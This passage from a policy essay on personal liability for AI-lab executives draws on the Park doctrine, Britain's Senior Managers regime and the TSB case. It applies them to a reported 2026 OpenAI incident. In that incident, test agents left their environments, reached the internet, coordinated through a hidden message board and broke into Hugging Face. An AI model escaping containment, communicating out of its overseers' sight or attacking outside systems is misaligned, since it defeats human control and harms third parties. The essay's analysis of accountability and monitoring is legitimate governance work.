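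Acme pleaded guilty to all five counts, and Park went to trial. He had delegated sanitation along with other "normal operating duties", and kept for himself what Acme's vice president for legal affairs called the "big, broad, principles" of running the company. After the January letter he had consulted the vice president, who said the head of the Baltimore division was investigating and would put things right. Park testified that he did not think he could have done anything more constructive. But he conceded that mostly the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities, and that the system "wasn't working perfectly". The jury convicted him on every count, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

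In *United States v. Park* (1975), six U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld a corporate officer's conviction. Under their test, the prosecution must prove that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. It need not prove that he knew of the violation or took part in it.

The officer can reply that he was "powerless", because the act does not require what is "objectively impossible". If he produces some evidence of this, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. A footnote in Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion suggests that this defence is narrow. Burger reasoned that even if no chief executive could control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still be able to keep 16 warehouses clean.

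Justice Potter Stewart dissented with two colleagues, on narrower grounds than Murphy's. He agreed that an officer could be guilty without knowing of the violation, and he read the majority as requiring negligence. But the trial judge had told the jurors only to decide whether Park had "authority and responsibility in the situation". Stewart thought this amounted to telling them to find Park guilty if they thought he was guilty. The criticism is fair, and it points to a question the majority left unclear, which is whether an officer is guilty if he took all the care anyone could reasonably expect but was not literally powerless to prevent the violation. Lawyers still disagree about the answer.

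*Park* is also a weaker precedent for convicting ignorant executives than is often thought, because Park had received one letter about rodents before the Baltimore inspection and a second before the violation in the last count. The majority approved of showing the jury the first letter as evidence that he must have known his system of delegation was faulty.

### Short sentences and a long ban

A first violation of the act is a misdemeanour punishable by up to one year in prison. A repeat violation, or one with intent to defraud or mislead, can bring up to three years. The doctrine has also spread beyond food and drugs to the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act, which Mondaq's *Introduction* to the doctrine notes can make a "responsible corporate officer" liable. Crimes under these acts generally require negligence or knowledge, so naming officers widened the range of possible defendants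 without removing the need for fault. In *United States v. Iverson* (1998), a federal appeals court held that an officer is a "responsible corporate officer" if he has the authority to control the activity that causes the pollution, even if he never used that authority and the company never assigned the matter to him.

For a long time the usual penalty was a fine, so the case of Jack and Peter DeCoster shocked the food industry. Jack owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with about five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. From 2006, tests of the hens and barns found salmonella more and more often, but the company tested its eggs only once before July 2010. Federal health officials estimated that contaminated eggs made about 56,000 Americans ill in 2010. Inspectors found live rodents in the laying areas and, in one building, manure piled to the rafters.

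Both men pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers. The prosecution accepted that neither had known the eggs were contaminated when the company shipped them, but the judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. The Eighth Circuit appeals court upheld the sentences two to one in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Faegre Baker Daniels' *A Little Knowledge Goes a Long Way* (2017).

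The consequences of a conviction can be much worse than the sentence. In 2007 three senior executives of Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty as responsible officers, because they had failed to stop employees from marketing the painkiller OxyContin as less addictive than its rivals. None went to prison. Each received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $5,000 fine, and they gave up about $34.5 million in pay between them. The Department of Health and Human Services then excluded them from federal health programmes for 20 years, which it reduced to 12 after internal appeals. Medicare does not pay for anything that an excluded person supplies, so a drug company has little reason to employ one.

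The executives challenged the ban in court. In *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), the D.C. Circuit held that the department could exclude them because their misdemeanours were connected with the company's fraud, even though they had not admitted to any fraud. But the court sent the case back for the department to reconsider, because the statute sets a normal period of three years and the department had not properly explained why it chose 12.

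### Thirteen prosecutions in two decades

Prosecutors used the doctrine extensively in the 1960s and 1970s, according to FDA Law Blog's *Will We See More Strict Liability Prosecutions?* (2009). The law firm Skadden (2018) found that cases were rare in the three decades after *Park*. The FDA's practice had been to use the doctrine only against executives who had received a warning or otherwise knew of the violation. Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Intensifies Pressure Against Corporate Executives in Off-Label Marketing Arena* (2007) noted that the Purdue prosecution departed from that practice. In 2010 the agency's commissioner promised more such cases. A year later the agency published the factors it would consider, including whether the official ignored earlier warnings, according to Medmarc's *FDA Prosecution under the Park Doctrine*.

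The promised increase in prosecutions was small. Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim (2022), in *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers*, searched legal databases and press releases and found 13 prosecutions of executives since 2000, at six drug and device companies. Eleven executives pleaded guilty and juries convicted the other two. Sentences ranged from no prison time to nine months. The count excludes food and environmental cases, including the DeCosters'.

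Prosecutors mostly used the doctrine against people they could have accused of something worse. In ten of the 13 cases, they also alleged that the executive was complicit or personally involved. Daval and colleagues found that only the three Purdue prosecutions rested entirely on the defendants' positions. Of the 16 largest settlements with drug companies over violations of the act between 2000 and 2015, only Purdue's came with a conviction of this kind. The misdemeanour can also serve as a fallback. In 2016, a jury acquitted two executives of the device maker Acclarent of felonies but convicted them of misdemeanours.

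Federal policy has since turned against such cases. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, which describes strict-liability offences as "generally disfavored". It tells prosecutors to focus on people who knew their conduct was unlawful, and agencies to consider civil penalties for the rest. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in *What the New Executive Order on “Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations” Means*, expects fewer environmental prosecutions and a focus on intentional misconduct.

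The order does not change the statutes, overrule *Park* or bind the states, and a later president could withdraw it, as President Biden did with a similar order from Trump's first term (Bragg, McQuaid and Reynolds, 2025, *Key Insights on President Trump's Executive Order Limiting Criminal Enforcement*). The order also might not apply to an AI law. It defines a "criminal regulatory offense" as a federal regulation with a criminal penalty, so a crime that Congress wrote directly into a statute may fall outside it. It also exempts laws related to national security, which Congress might well cite as a reason for regulating frontier models.

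### Why it might suit a lab better than a knowledge test

Under *Park*, a chief executive who arranges not to be told of problems does not escape liability by doing so. His ignorance may even hurt his defense, because a jury will wonder why he had no system for finding out.

Authority is also much easier to prove than knowledge. At Park's trial, Acme's vice president for legal affairs read out the bylaw that gave the chief executive general supervision of the business. A prosecutor would need internal messages and probably several cooperative witnesses to show what OpenAI's chief executive knew about the agents' message board in June 2026, but might need only an organisation chart to show that he could have ordered the tests to stop.

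The doctrine also applies before anyone gets hurt. Food is adulterated if a company has held it in unsanitary conditions where it "may have become contaminated with filth", and the opinion in *Park* mentions no customer who fell ill. The proposed ARCH Act would apply only after a catastrophe, but a rule modelled on *Park* could have applied weeks before the July break-in, to whatever requirement the company had broken by then. It also would not matter that no human subordinate had committed a crime, which is the main obstacle to using superior responsibility.

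### Prison without fault

The DeCosters argued that their prison sentences violated due process. They relied on *Guminga* and the Pennsylvania tavern case, in which state courts had refused to allow employers to be imprisoned for illegal sales by their staff. Business groups supported them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *United States v. DeCoster* (2015) summarises a brief's argument that the Supreme Court had allowed fines for responsible officers but had never approved imprisonment under strict liability.

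The Eighth Circuit answered that an officer's liability under the act is not vicarious, because he is liable for his own failure to prevent the violation. This is convincing only if the officer actually failed at something. The court added that three months was a relatively short sentence and that a misdemeanour conviction does not gravely damage a person's reputation. This is hard to reconcile with the Purdue case, in which a misdemeanour led to a 12-year ban.

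The judges were also less united than the result suggests. Judge Raymond Gruender read *Park* as requiring negligence, and he voted to uphold the sentences only because the trial judge had found the DeCosters negligent. Judge Arlen Beam dissented because, in his view, neither man had a guilty mind. Two of the three judges therefore saw a serious constitutional problem in imprisoning an officer merely for his position. An AI law could avoid most of this problem by allowing fines and bans without proof of fault but requiring negligence for a prison sentence.

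Critics also object on moral grounds. An essay from the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, describes the doctrine as convicting officers for wrongdoing "on their watch" without proof of personal fault. In *No Walk in the Park*, a reply to Daval and colleagues, the food and drug lawyers Wasserstein and Ellison (2022) accept that a company without proper compliance staff deserves punishment, but they object to prosecuting individuals who were neither involved in nor aware of the violation.

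Burger replied in *Park* that the duty is "demanding, and perhaps onerous", but that the public may expect this much of people who choose to run businesses that affect its health. This seems a good reason to fine a well-paid executive who slipped up, but it is a much weaker reason to imprison one who made no mistake.

The one-year maximum doesn't cap a leader's total sentence, because Wasserstein and Ellison note that prosecutors can seek consecutive sentences for separate counts. If each of OpenAI's 80 or more admitted losses of control were a separate offence, a leader could in theory face a lifetime in prison, so a legislature would have to cap the total sentence.

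Another objection is that prosecutors hardly ever use the rule, so it cannot do much good. Daval and colleagues suggest that prosecutors prefer cases of intentional wrongdoing and may doubt that a jury would convict for less. Supporters can reply that the threat alone may make executives behave better. Daval and colleagues are sceptical because drug companies kept breaking the law, though nobody knows how often they would have broken it without the doctrine.

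A rarely used law also gives prosecutors wide discretion. If it makes dozens of executives guilty and prosecutors charge only one, the choice of defendant matters more than the trial. Frankfurter was content to trust prosecutors' good sense. That trust is harder to accept for frontier AI, where the federal government negotiates directly with the heads of a handful of companies and could use the threat of a charge as leverage.

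### What the company must first have done wrong

This view can make a leader liable only if the company has broken a law. The food and drug act forbids holding food where rodents can contaminate it, and an inspector can see whether a warehouse complies. Labs have no such standard for containing their agents. According to Nair (2026), in *Florida AG Proposes Criminal Liability for AI Chatbots That Aid Crimes*, Florida's September proposal would make practical control over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings a basis for criminal liability, but it is aimed at companies. It also applies only when a chatbot takes part in somebody's crime, so it would not be a general rule about containment.

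Congress could forbid developers to let an agent out of its test environment, but nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will stay where its developer puts it. Park, by contrast, could hire exterminators who knew how to keep rats out of a warehouse. Every defendant would claim to have been powerless to prevent the escape, and some would be right. Beam made a similar point about the DeCosters, arguing that salmonella was an inherent problem of large-scale egg production.

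It would be fairer to start with a duty that any lab can fulfil, such as reporting a serious incident on time. California's SB 53 puts such a duty on the company alone. A version that also covered officers might read as follows:

1. A frontier developer must report a serious containment incident to the regulator within 72 hours after any employee or contractor learns of it.
2. A serious containment incident occurs when an AI agent, without the developer's permission, gains access to a computer or network outside its assigned environment.
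3. If the developer misses the deadline, every officer who had the authority to ensure a timely report, and failed to do so, commits an offence. The prosecution need not prove that the officer knew of the incident.
4. An officer who was powerless to prevent the failure is not guilty. Once the officer produces evidence of this, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.
5. A court may fine an officer or bar him or her from managing a frontier developer for up to three years. It may impose prison, for up to a year in total, only on an officer who was at least negligent.

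The 72 hours begin when the first employee learns of the incident, so nobody gains time by keeping the news from the chief executive. If the rule had been in force in late May 2026, when an OpenAI team saw agents on the internet, the company would have had three days to report the incident. If it had missed that deadline, its responsible officers would have been committing an offence weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

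| Person | Authority over the report | Likely result if the lab misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who first sees the escape | Can raise an alert, but is not an officer | Not liable |
| Head of security | Runs the team that handles incidents | Liable if the team did not pass the incident on |
| General counsel | Sends reports to regulators | Liable if the incident reached the legal department, or if counsel could have required security to report it |
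| Chief executive | Can decide who reports and check that they do | Liable unless powerless |
| Outside director | Oversees the managers but does not run the company | Probably not liable, because not an officer |

The chief executive cannot watch every test run, just as Park could not inspect 874 shops, but he can make sure the company has a working channel for reporting escapes. He would have a much better defence if an engineer had hidden an escape and deleted the logs, though a prosecutor would ask why one engineer could delete them.

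A harder case is a chief executive who built a good reporting system and tested it regularly, but whose head of security once forgot to send an email. The chief executive was not powerless, since he could have had a second person check. He is guilty on the strictest reading of *Park* but not on Gruender's. The draft follows the strict reading for fines and bans. Many people would accept a fine here but find a three-year ban too harsh, so a legislature might reasonably also require negligence for the ban.

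The draft would not have covered OpenAI's handling of the break-in itself, because the company acknowledged its part two days after its alarms went off. A lab that monitored its agents less would also have fewer incidents to report, so the law would also have to require labs to keep monitors running during tests. Slabe, who draws on *Dotterweich* and *Park* in proposing a company offence, warns that reporting rules cannot mark conduct as wrongful, though they can reveal what happened. An officer convicted under the draft would be guilty of failing to report, and deciding to run dangerous tests without monitors would still be legal.

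The draft could also make the head of security, the general counsel and the chief executive all guilty of the same missed report, though each may reasonably have believed that one of the others was sending it.

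## The view that duties should be assigned to named executives in advance

If any of three officers could send a report, a company can avoid confusion by deciding beforehand which of them must. Banks in Britain have had to do this since 2016. Every senior executive has a written list of responsibilities, and if the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can ask what that executive did to prevent it. A similar law for AI would make a frontier developer name in advance the person responsible for keeping its agents from escaping.

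### Why Parliament wanted names

The British government spent tens of billions of pounds rescuing banks in 2008, and its regulator, the Financial Services Authority, then punished almost nobody. It took no action against Fred Goodwin, who had run Royal Bank of Scotland. At HBOS, another large lender that collapsed, it penalised only Peter Cummings, the head of corporate lending, and neither of the two chief executives he had worked under. It fined Cummings £500,000 in 2012 and banned him from senior posts in finance.

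In 2012, after it emerged that traders had rigged a benchmark interest rate, Parliament set up a commission on banking standards, chaired by the Conservative MP Andrew Tyrie. Its final report, *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), concluded that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. If three committees had approved a disastrous loan, for example, no one person could be held responsible for it. The commission wanted each important responsibility in a bank assigned to one person. Parliament enacted much of this later that year, and the resulting Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in March 2016.

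### How the British regime works

Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

A bank must get a regulator's approval before anyone becomes its chief executive, finance director or head of risk, or takes certain other senior posts. The regulator checks whether the candidate is honest and competent enough for that job. It has three months to decide, and the FCA (2026) reports meeting that deadline for 99.7 percent of applications in its latest quarterly figures.

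The bank files a statement of responsibilities with the application, listing what the candidate will be in charge of. The bank also keeps a responsibilities map, a single document showing how all the statements fit together and who reports to whom. Regulators publish a list of responsibilities that every bank must assign to somebody. If part of the business is still not covered, the most senior executive in charge of it needs approval too, so the map should have no gaps.

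Under the conduct rules, nearly all staff must act with integrity, take due care and be open with regulators. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under control and within the rules, delegate only to suitable people and supervise them, and tell regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to hear.

Senior managers also have a statutory duty of responsibility. To penalise a manager under it, a regulator must prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity in which this happened, and that they did not take the steps someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take. This is a negligence standard. The penalties are fines, public censure, restrictions and bans, but not prison.

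The main difference from the *Park* doctrine is that the executive knows beforehand what he is responsible for. A British banker, for example, has a signed document that sets out his responsibilities. John Park, by contrast, learned at his trial how far his authority over Acme's warehouses could make him guilty.

### The burden of proof and the crime of wrecking a bank

Parliament originally made the regime much harsher. Under the 2013 act, once a regulator had proved that a bank broke a rule, the manager responsible for that area would have been guilty of misconduct unless he could show that he had taken reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Lawyers warned that this might violate the right to a fair trial. In October 2015, five months before the provision was due to take effect, the Treasury dropped it. The government was about to extend the regime to tens of thousands of smaller firms,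 and it thought reversing the burden of proof would be disproportionate for them. The duty of responsibility replaced the provision in 2016.

This change mattered more than Andrew Bailey, then head of the PRA, suggested when he called it one of process and not of substance. A manager has to take the same steps either way, but if the records are missing or ambiguous, the manager now wins. This would matter a great deal at an AI lab, because the lab holds nearly all the records. A legislature that kept the burden on the regulator would at least have to require labs to record who approved each dangerous test and on what evidence.

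The 2013 act also made it a crime to cause a financial institution to fail, with a maximum sentence of seven years. A senior manager is guilty if he takes, or fails to stop, a decision that he knows might cause the bank to collapse, his conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in his position, and the bank collapses as a result. Tyrie's commission had proposed a wider offence of reckless misconduct, which depended less strictly on a collapse.

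Nobody appears to have been prosecuted for the offence. Banks seldom fail, and when one does, a prosecutor would struggle to attribute the failure to a single decision. The offence is not on the government's list of planned reforms in 2026. An equivalent for AI would presumably apply only after a catastrophe, as the ARCH Act would.

### The chief information officer who trusted a letter

The case of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the British bank TSB, is the closest to what an AI lab might face, because it concerned a technical project and how far an executive may rely on a supplier's word. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) describes it in detail.

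TSB separated from Lloyds in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took it over, TSB decided to move its 5.2 million customers to a new version of Sabadell's platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run the platform. Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS in Spain until TSB hired him in October 2015, so he was supervising a supplier he had recently run.

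Abarca was clearly in charge of the migration. His statement of responsibilities covered designing and managing it, and TSB's map made him accountable for carrying it out. He was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS, and TSB's register of major risks listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt services.

SABIS depended on 85 subcontractors, with whom TSB had no direct contracts. TSB moved a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and all had problems. In October 2017 Abarca and other executives reported that some incidents came from defects that testing had missed, and that recovery had been too slow. TSB never formally reassessed whether SABIS could handle the rest of the migration.

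On April 4, 2018, less than three weeks before the main move, SABIS asked the four subcontractors it considered critical to confirm that they were ready. The next day, when three had replied, SABIS wrote to Abarca that a few tests remained but that it felt "comfortable" they would reveal no cause for concern. The subcontractors' replies were partly promises, and all but one of the four listed unfinished tasks or tests. SABIS did not pass the replies on at the time, and Abarca did not check whether SABIS had questioned them.

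The remaining tests finished on April 17. Abarca did not ask SABIS for a new letter. That day he assured the board in a signed statement that SABIS was prepared, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's papers did not include the earlier letter.

TSB moved its customers over the weekend of April 20 to 22, after which it was practically impossible to go back. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did technology in the branches. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December. The bank paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*. It also paid a joint penalty of £48.65 million to the two regulators, according to the Bank of England.

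In April 2023, almost five years after the migration, the PRA fined Abarca for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised SABIS properly. It set the fine at £116,600, which was 15 percent of his annual income of £777,357, and took off 30 percent because he settled. He paid £81,620, a little over five weeks' income. The PRA found that his conduct was outside "the range of reasonable responses" for a chief information officer in his position, but did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

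The direct causes of the breakdown were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding. The PRA asked how Abarca had tested someone else's assurance, and did not have to show that he should have spotted the faults. He had missed some fairly ordinary steps: reassessing the supplier after the early failures, reading the subcontractors' replies, asking for a new letter once the tests were finished, and showing it to the board. An AI executive who approves a test because a colleague says the enclosure is secure would have to answer much the same questions.

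The decision was still somewhat hard on Abarca. The PRA acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the migration from November 2017, when TSB was not ready, and that he had cooperated with its investigation, but it did not reduce his fine for either.

### Few penalties and a lighter regime

Such cases are rare. By September 2020 the FCA had opened 34 investigations involving a senior manager, according to its *Freedom of Information* (2020), although the regime by then covered 811 banks, building societies and credit unions, 546 insurers and about 48,000 other firms. The consultancy Bovill later counted 64 investigations and one penalty, according to Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR*. The two regulators fined Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, £642,430 in 2018, and GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* identifies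 this as the one penalty. Staley had tried to find out who wrote an anonymous letter criticising a new recruit.

Investigators have also dropped most of their cases. The law firm HSF Kramer (2024) obtained figures showing that between 2022 and October 2024 the FCA took action in two senior-manager cases and closed 28 without action. It opened 12 cases in 2022, 11 in 2023 and one in the first ten months of 2024. The FCA's chair admitted to a House of Lords committee that it had once investigated almost every case it received. Its chief executive wants no more than a third of cases to end without action. Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement* (2026) reports that, across all the FCA's enforcement work, 44 percent of cases ended that way in 2025/26, down from 52 percent a year earlier.

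The low numbers mean that regulators have hardly tested the most important part of the regime, but the regime has not necessarily failed, since it may have made managers behave better. Staley and Abarca were both fined for their own conduct, in Abarca's case for the assurance he gave the board. After Abarca's case, Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* remarked that it would be interesting to see whether a senior manager might one day be held liable for failings by people below him.

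The UK government is now cutting the regime back. In July 2025 it announced that it wanted to halve the burden on firms while keeping individual accountability. Its *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises 58 responses to the plans. Most complaints were about certification, the regime's lower tier, which requires firms to check every year that staff in risky jobs below senior management are fit to do them. Firms with many such staff carry out thousands of assessments, and several respondents considered the certificate a formality. Firms also complained that they had to update statements of responsibilities for temporary changes, such as cover for an absent colleague.

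The regulators made a first set of changes in April 2026, most of which took effect on April 24 (FCA, *PS26/6*, 2026). The remaining changes need legislation. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that the government introduced a Financial Services and Markets Bill in the House of Lords in May. The bill would remove certification and the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities from the statute and leave both to the regulators. It was still not law in early November, when *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA* (Salem and Borley, 2026) discussed its likely effects.

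In October the regulators proposed ending certification for about 139,000 people (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026). Firms could also appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator, without waiting for approval. The FCA concedes that it might then have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* fear unsuitable appointments. After ten years, Britain is reducing the paperwork and vetting, but a named person would still answer for each area, and the duty of responsibility would apply even to managers whom no regulator had approved. Final rules are due in the first half of 2027.

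### Australia, Ireland and the Online Safety Act

Other countries have copied the British regime, the law firm DAC Beachcroft notes, and two of the copies differ from it in useful ways.

Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025. A large company must hold back at least 40 percent of an executive's bonus for four years or more, and reduce the bonus if the executive fails in his duties. Holding back the bonus partly answers the complaint that an executive can collect the gains from a risk and leave before the losses arrive. Australia put these bonus rules in the same act as executives' duties, whereas Britain defers bankers' bonuses under separate rules. Australian regulators register executives but do not approve them first. They can disqualify an executive who fails in his duties, but the act provides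 no fine for that failure alone. An executive can be fined if he helps the company to break the act.

Ireland passed its law in 2023 and has applied the main duties to executives since July 2024. Its central bank used to have to prove that a firm had broken a rule before it could punish an individual for taking part. It can now act directly against a person who breaches the conduct standards that apply to him. The High Court must confirm any penalty, which protects executives from an overconfident regulator. The regime for senior executives covers only banks, insurers and some investment firms.

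Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, which regulates social media and search companies, is much narrower and adds the threat of prison. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, demands information from a company, it can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the reply. If the company then commits an offence, such as knowingly giving false information, the named manager is also guilty if he failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. In serious cases he can be sentenced to up to two years in prison. After a revolt by Conservative backbenchers, the government also made it an offence for companies to defy certain Ofcom orders to protect children, and their officers can be guilty too.

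| Law | What it adds to the British banking model | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's Financial Accountability Regime | Deferred bonuses that the company must cut after a failure | Advance approval, and fines for failing in one's duties |
| Ireland's accountability regime | Action against a person without first proving a breach by the firm, and a court's confirmation | Most financial firms outside banking, insurance and investment |
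| Online Safety Act | Prison for a named manager | A named manager for each area of the business |

Ofcom's powers would be easy to adapt to AI. A regulator could order a lab to keep its monitors running during tests of hacking ability, and only defying the order would be a crime. Executives would know exactly what they had to do, and juries would not have to decide how well a lab can contain an agent.

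### A responsibilities map for a frontier lab

The closest existing provision for AI developers is in the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta refused. In its chapter on safety and security, signatories promise to define who at every level of the company is responsible for managing systemic risks, including loss of control of a model.

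The code divides the work into overseeing the risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring the managers, and checking independently that the system works. A company can satisfy the commitment by having a board committee oversee the risks and the executives who run activities such as research and product development manage them. Another executive, who does not run those activities, must then do the monitoring. This is sensible because someone who wants a test finished quickly should not be the only one judging whether it is safe. Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Such a promise would have been useful to OpenAI's safety team, which was disbanded.

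But the code does not make any of these people answerable to a regulator. No authority approves them, and if they fail, the European Commission can fine only the company. A full senior-manager regime would add a public list of names and a personal penalty. For a lab like OpenAI, the map might assign six posts:

| Post | Responsible for | What the holder would have had to answer for in July 2026 |
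|---|---|---|
| Chief product officer | Deciding whether to release a model to customers | Probably nothing, as the main model was not meant for release |
| Chief research officer | All use of unreleased models inside the company | The restart on July 7 |
| Chief information security officer | Test enclosures, networks and alarms | The response to the alert of June 27 |
| Head of safety evaluation | The design of dangerous tests and the reading of their results | The impossible tasks that many agents received |
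| General counsel | Reports of incidents to regulators and victims | The timing of the notice to Hugging Face |
| Chief executive | Budgets, deadlines, disputes between the other five, and anything the map leaves out | The pace and staffing of the tests |

Under this system, OpenAI would have had to decide before July who could stop and restart a run, and to give their names to a regulator. Instead, it promised afterwards to make that decision.

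The chief executive is responsible for any duty not assigned to another executive, so a company cannot leave a duty unassigned and then claim that nobody was responsible for it. For instance, if no other executive is responsible for the agents that staff use to write code, the chief executive is.

### One executive's statement

The chief research officer would have the most unusual post, because AI laws and company policies have concentrated on releases. A statement for that officer might read as follows:

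1. The chief research officer is responsible for every use of an unreleased model inside the company, including training, evaluation and everyday work by staff.
2. Before an AI agent begins a test in which it could attack other computers, the officer or a named deputy must approve a written plan. The plan lists what the agent can reach, which safeguards are off, which monitors are running and who is watching them.
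3. The officer can stop any run immediately. So can the security engineer on call, without asking the officer.
4. After an agent has left its assigned environment, only the officer can approve a restart. The approval must record what happened, what has changed and how somebody tested the change.
5. The officer may delegate the approvals in paragraph 2 but not those in paragraph 4, and must check a sample of delegated approvals every month.
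6. The chief information security officer builds the test environments, and the head of safety evaluation designs the tests. The chief research officer must not run a test that either of them has refused in writing, unless the chief executive overrules the refusal and informs the board.
7. Every month the officer reports all escapes, restarts and refusals to the board's safety committee.

An agent's escape would make the officer guilty only if he had failed to take the precautions that a competent person in the same post would have taken, given what was known at the time. British regulators say they judge managers this way, without the benefit of hindsight.

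Suppose this statement had been in force on July 7. The security team tells the officer that it has made repairs after the outage and cleared a message board, but does not understand what the board was. A competent officer would at least ask who had been writing on it. Until he had an answer, he could delay the restart, or restart only a few agents with the monitors running and an engineer watching. If he approved a full restart because the repairs were finished, he would be in much the same position as Abarca was with SABIS's letter.

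The result might be different if the security team had investigated the board and wrongly concluded that it was a harmless testing tool. If the team had also shown the officer a trial in which agents tried to communicate and failed, he would probably have taken reasonable steps, even though the agents had a new board a day later. He is entitled to rely on experts if he asks for their evidence and it appears sound.

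The May sighting of agents on the internet is harder to judge. The officer could not have acted on a report that never reached him. But paragraph 4 makes him responsible for restarts after any escape, so a regulator would ask what he had done to make sure he heard about escapes. In this respect the statement is stricter than a law that punishes leaders only for what they knew.

Like the *Park* doctrine, the British duty of responsibility requires a breach by the company, and labs have few specific rules to break. But California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, and a state could also require the developer to name an executive responsible for each promise in it. The state would then not have to write a containment standard for the whole industry. A lab could protect its executives by promising very little, however, so a regulator would need the power to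 reject a vague framework.

### A regulator that can judge the work

A regulator has to understand a job to decide who is fit for it and what a competent person would have done in it. In the United States no agency approves the executives of AI developers. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, argues for binding rules but accepts that labs can currently evaluate their models better than regulators can. Ayobami therefore proposes an independent body that would accredit outside auditors, require labs to hire them and review their reports, and could inspect the riskiest systems itself.

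Abarca's case suggests that the regulator would need less expertise than this objection implies. A regulator without much programming skill could see that an executive relied on a letter about unfinished tests, and could find out whether the monitors were on without knowing how to train a frontier model.

An AI regulator would find it harder to decide what is reasonable. The PRA could compare Abarca with technology chiefs at many other banks, and it had detailed rules on outsourcing, but there are only a few frontier developers. If all of them restarted tests as readily as OpenAI did in July, a careless restart would be within the range of reasonable responses. Weil's complaint about negligence law applies here too, since common practice may be inadequate. The regulator would have to publish minimum expectations and revise them often.

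Approval also gives the government power over who runs an AI company. A bank regulator that rejects a candidate affects one of hundreds of banks, but a president who could block the next head of OpenAI or Anthropic might use that power for reasons unrelated to safety. Registration on the Australian model would avoid most of this risk, because a regulator could remove an executive only after a proven failure.

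### The cost of the paperwork

The FCA estimates that its latest proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53 percent of the regime's cost to them, according to EconoTimes. The regime therefore now costs them roughly £430 million a year. But much of the burden comes from certifying staff below senior management, which a law for AI labs could leave out. Preparing half a dozen statements at each of a few very large companies would cost almost nothing by comparison.

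A more serious worry is that executives will produce documents instead of taking care. TSB's board received a 972-page memorandum on whether to migrate. It included statements from the heads of the bank's divisions that their areas were ready, which the PRA found were identical except for Abarca's extra paragraph about SABIS. Consultants had also written more than 40 reports on the project, but the bank still did not know whether its supplier was ready.

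To limit this, the sample statement calls for evidence at only two points, before a dangerous test and before a restart. Even so, a nervous officer might demand a 50-page plan for every test, and researchers might just copy the previous plan.

Another drawback is the effect on recruitment. Several British firms told the UK government that the accountability rules deterred foreign candidates, particularly Americans. This is better evidence that lab leaders would go elsewhere than most of what opponents of personal liability have offered. However, the firms had an interest in lighter rules, and the government did not publish how many candidates had declined.

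### Blame that stops halfway up

A responsibilities map can protect the chief executive by assigning every dangerous task to someone else. Abarca was a senior executive at TSB but did not run it, and neither regulator announced a penalty against Paul Pester, the chief executive, who left in September 2018.

Yet some of the pressure on the project came from higher up. In September 2017, almost a month before it had finished and approved a new plan, TSB announced publicly that it would migrate early the next year. The work soon fell behind, and TSB departed from several of its own testing principles to keep to the schedule. The PRA accepts that TSB and Abarca always believed they would not migrate until the bank was ready. But a public deadline makes it harder for the person in charge of the work to say that the bank is not ready.

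Some respondents told the UK government that having too few senior managers could leave gaps or overburden those who remained. A lab could also name too many. If it names twenty people, each will have a small area and little power, and a regulator will find it easier to blame a team leader than the executive who refused her request for more engineers. A regulator should therefore reject any statement that makes a person responsible for a risk without giving them the authority to stop the activity that causes it.

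The real decision-maker may work for another company. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose executives can set its budget and deadlines. The British regime has a category for people in a parent company who have significant influence over a regulated firm, and an AI law would need a similar one.

Within the lab, the chief executive's own statement must include deadlines and resources, and he must not be able to delegate them. If the chief research officer asks in writing for two more weeks to find out what a message board is, and the chief executive refuses, the chief executive should have to answer for the restart.

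## Whether a personal threat adds anything to a company penalty

Suppose a chief executive refuses to give his research chief two more weeks to find out what a message board is. A law could punish him for refusing with a fine, a ban or prison. Threatening him personally is worthwhile only if the damages his company would owe after an escape don't already give him enough reason to wait. Economists have studied this question for decades, mostly for ordinary employees.

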